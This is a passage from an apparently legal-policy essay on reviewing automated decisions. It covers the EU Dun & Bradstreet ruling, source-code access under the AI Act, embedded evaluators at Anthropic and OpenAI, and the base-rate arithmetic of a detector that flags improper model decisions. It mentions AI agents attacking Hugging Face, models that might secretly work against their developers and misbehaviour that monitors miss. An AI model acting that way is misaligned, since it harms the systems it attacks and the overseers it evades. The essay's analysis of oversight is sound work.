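The EU Court of Justice took a middle course in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. The court held that the credit company must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough,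 but it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what the paired tests on flood claims measure.

A company that thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access to trade secrets, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot decide in advance how to balance the customer's access against the company's secrecy. Judge Wald wanted a similar private review of the Diablo Canyon transcripts. The European customer does not need evidence of bad faith to get such a review.

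### When European authorities can read the code

The logging duties in the EU's AI Act leave developers considerable discretion, but the Act also lets national authorities inspect high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, which gives the rules as of July 27, 2026, developers must give the authorities full access to a system's documentation and its training and testing data, as far as the authorities' work requires.

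Paragraph 13 adds access to the source code, but only "upon a reasoned request". The authority must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and tests, audits and checks based on the developer's data and documents must have been exhausted or proved insufficient. The authority must keep what it obtains confidential. When it supervises AI systems that courts use, it may not interfere with judicial work.

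The bad-faith exception likewise treats deeper inspection as a last resort, but it requires suspected wrongdoing, whereas Article 74(13) requires that the existing evidence be insufficient. Suppose a model wrongly refuses Black farmers' claims twice as often as white farmers', and neither paired tests nor the training data explain the gap. A European authority could ask for the code even if it thought the developer was completely honest. The circularity objection to the bad-faith exception therefore has much less force against Article 74(13), because the authority has to show only that its question remains unanswered. The closest American equivalent is the other rule from *Overton Park*, which lets a court question officials who gave no reasons at the time.

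The European test can still fail when a fault is well hidden, because ordinary tests will then look sufficient. An authority might have had no grounds to look further into the two systems that agreed on 1,000 flood claims, even though one of them checked only for a form.

Paragraph 13 also mentions source code but not weights, which an auditor of a language model would want because they largely determine what a particular model does with a claim. Only authorities can use the provision, so a farmer who questioned a refusal would have to persuade an authority to act.

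### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers now admit outside evaluators without waiting for suspicion or for other tests to fail. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, which is too late because a model can cause harm inside the company long before then. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors the model. Apollo's example is the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development than the stage a final test would have covered.

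Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can read that material and publish their conclusions.

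Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its reports. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the company can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. The arrangement is still an improvement on some earlier ones. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

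METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why the power to redact matters. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and describe how its findings depended on the missing material. Readers still have to trust METR's account of evidence they cannot see, whereas a court reviewing an agency sees the evidence and takes the agency's honesty largely on trust.

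OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering four evaluators, which it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The main terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and the announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main terms |
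|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors missed | Samples of the model at different stages, its transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; can read raw written reasoning; cannot publish results on internal-only models |
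| Goodfire | Models' internal computation, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Goodfire's work comes closest to reading a model's "mind" and is also the least like an independent audit. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work for OpenAI.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Its complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

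Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the program fell far short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

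Some of these limits resemble the protections that officials have. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule may help employees speak freely, but it also gives the company some control over testimony about itself. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, whereas the farmer does not learn that a memo was withheld if the agency leaves it out of the record without listing it.

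Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, raises a more basic objection. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges answers that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, and that some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses. Gyges is right about the authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its government supervisor. Withdrawing access would embarrass a company that had publicly promised it, but the risk of embarrassment restrains a company less than a law would.

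Officials are also subject to standing inspection. Inspectors general can read their own agency's files without first showing bad faith, so the mental-process bar shields officials from litigants and courts more than from oversight in general. But neither inspectors general nor evaluators embedded at AI developers are there to decide one farmer's case. An embedded evaluator may never see the instructions the farm agency gave the model, let alone the claim it refused.

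### How many flags would be right

Standing access makes it possible to check every decision, but most alarms may then be false. Suppose researchers build a detector that reads a model's internal computation and flags decisions made for an improper reason. It catches 95 percent of improper decisions and wrongly flags 2 percent of proper ones. If *p* is the share of improper decisions among those it checks, then:

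share of flags that are right = 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*))

An agency could run the detector on every decision, of which 1 in 1,000 is improper. Or it could test only decisions where earlier evidence, such as a leaked email or a strange pattern of refusals, had raised the chance of impropriety to 1 in 5.

| | Every decision | Only suspicious decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions checked | 100,000 | 1,000 |
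| Improper decisions among them | 100 | 200 |
| Improper decisions flagged | 95 | 190 |
| Proper decisions flagged | 1,998 | 16 |
| Share of flags that are right | About 5% | About 92% |

The detector is equally accurate in both columns. In the first, proper decisions outnumber improper ones so heavily that a 2 percent error rate produces far more false flags than true ones. A court that treated a flag from routine screening as proof would be wrong about 19 times in 20. This is a reasonable argument for requiring some evidence before inspection, but that evidence need not necessarily amount to a strong showing, because half of this detector's flags would be right once the chance of an improper decision reached about 1 in 50.

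Supporters of routine screening can reply that a flag need only start an inquiry. Screening flags 2,093 of the 100,000 decisions, and an examiner who reviewed all the flagged files would find about one improper decision in every 22, compared with about one in every 1,000 files picked at random.

Examining only decisions that already look suspicious also misses improper ones that leave no outside evidence. Suppose only 10 of the 100 improper decisions leave such evidence, and those 10 are among 50 decisions that look suspicious. The detector would flag about 10 of the 50, nearly all correctly, but nobody would examine the other 90 improper decisions. Routine screening would miss only five of the 100.

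The harm from false alarms depends on what follows a flag. If every flag led to a deposition, officials would have to testify under oath about 1,998 proper decisions, which is close to the burden that the mental-process bar exists to prevent. For a model, the next step could be an automated rerun with one fact changed, and an examiner would need to read only the files that still looked wrong. Even at the same error rate, it can therefore be reasonable to require stronger evidence before questioning an official than before inspecting a model.

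The detector's rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because researchers would need a large set of decisions whose true reasons they already knew. The detector's mistakes might also cluster. If it misread a feature connected with hyphenated names, it would repeatedly flag the same farmers' claims, and a second test that relied on that feature would repeat the mistake. Genuine faults cluster too, since one model may handle every claim in the country. Fifty flags from a single county would be worth investigating even if each flag on its own was probably false.
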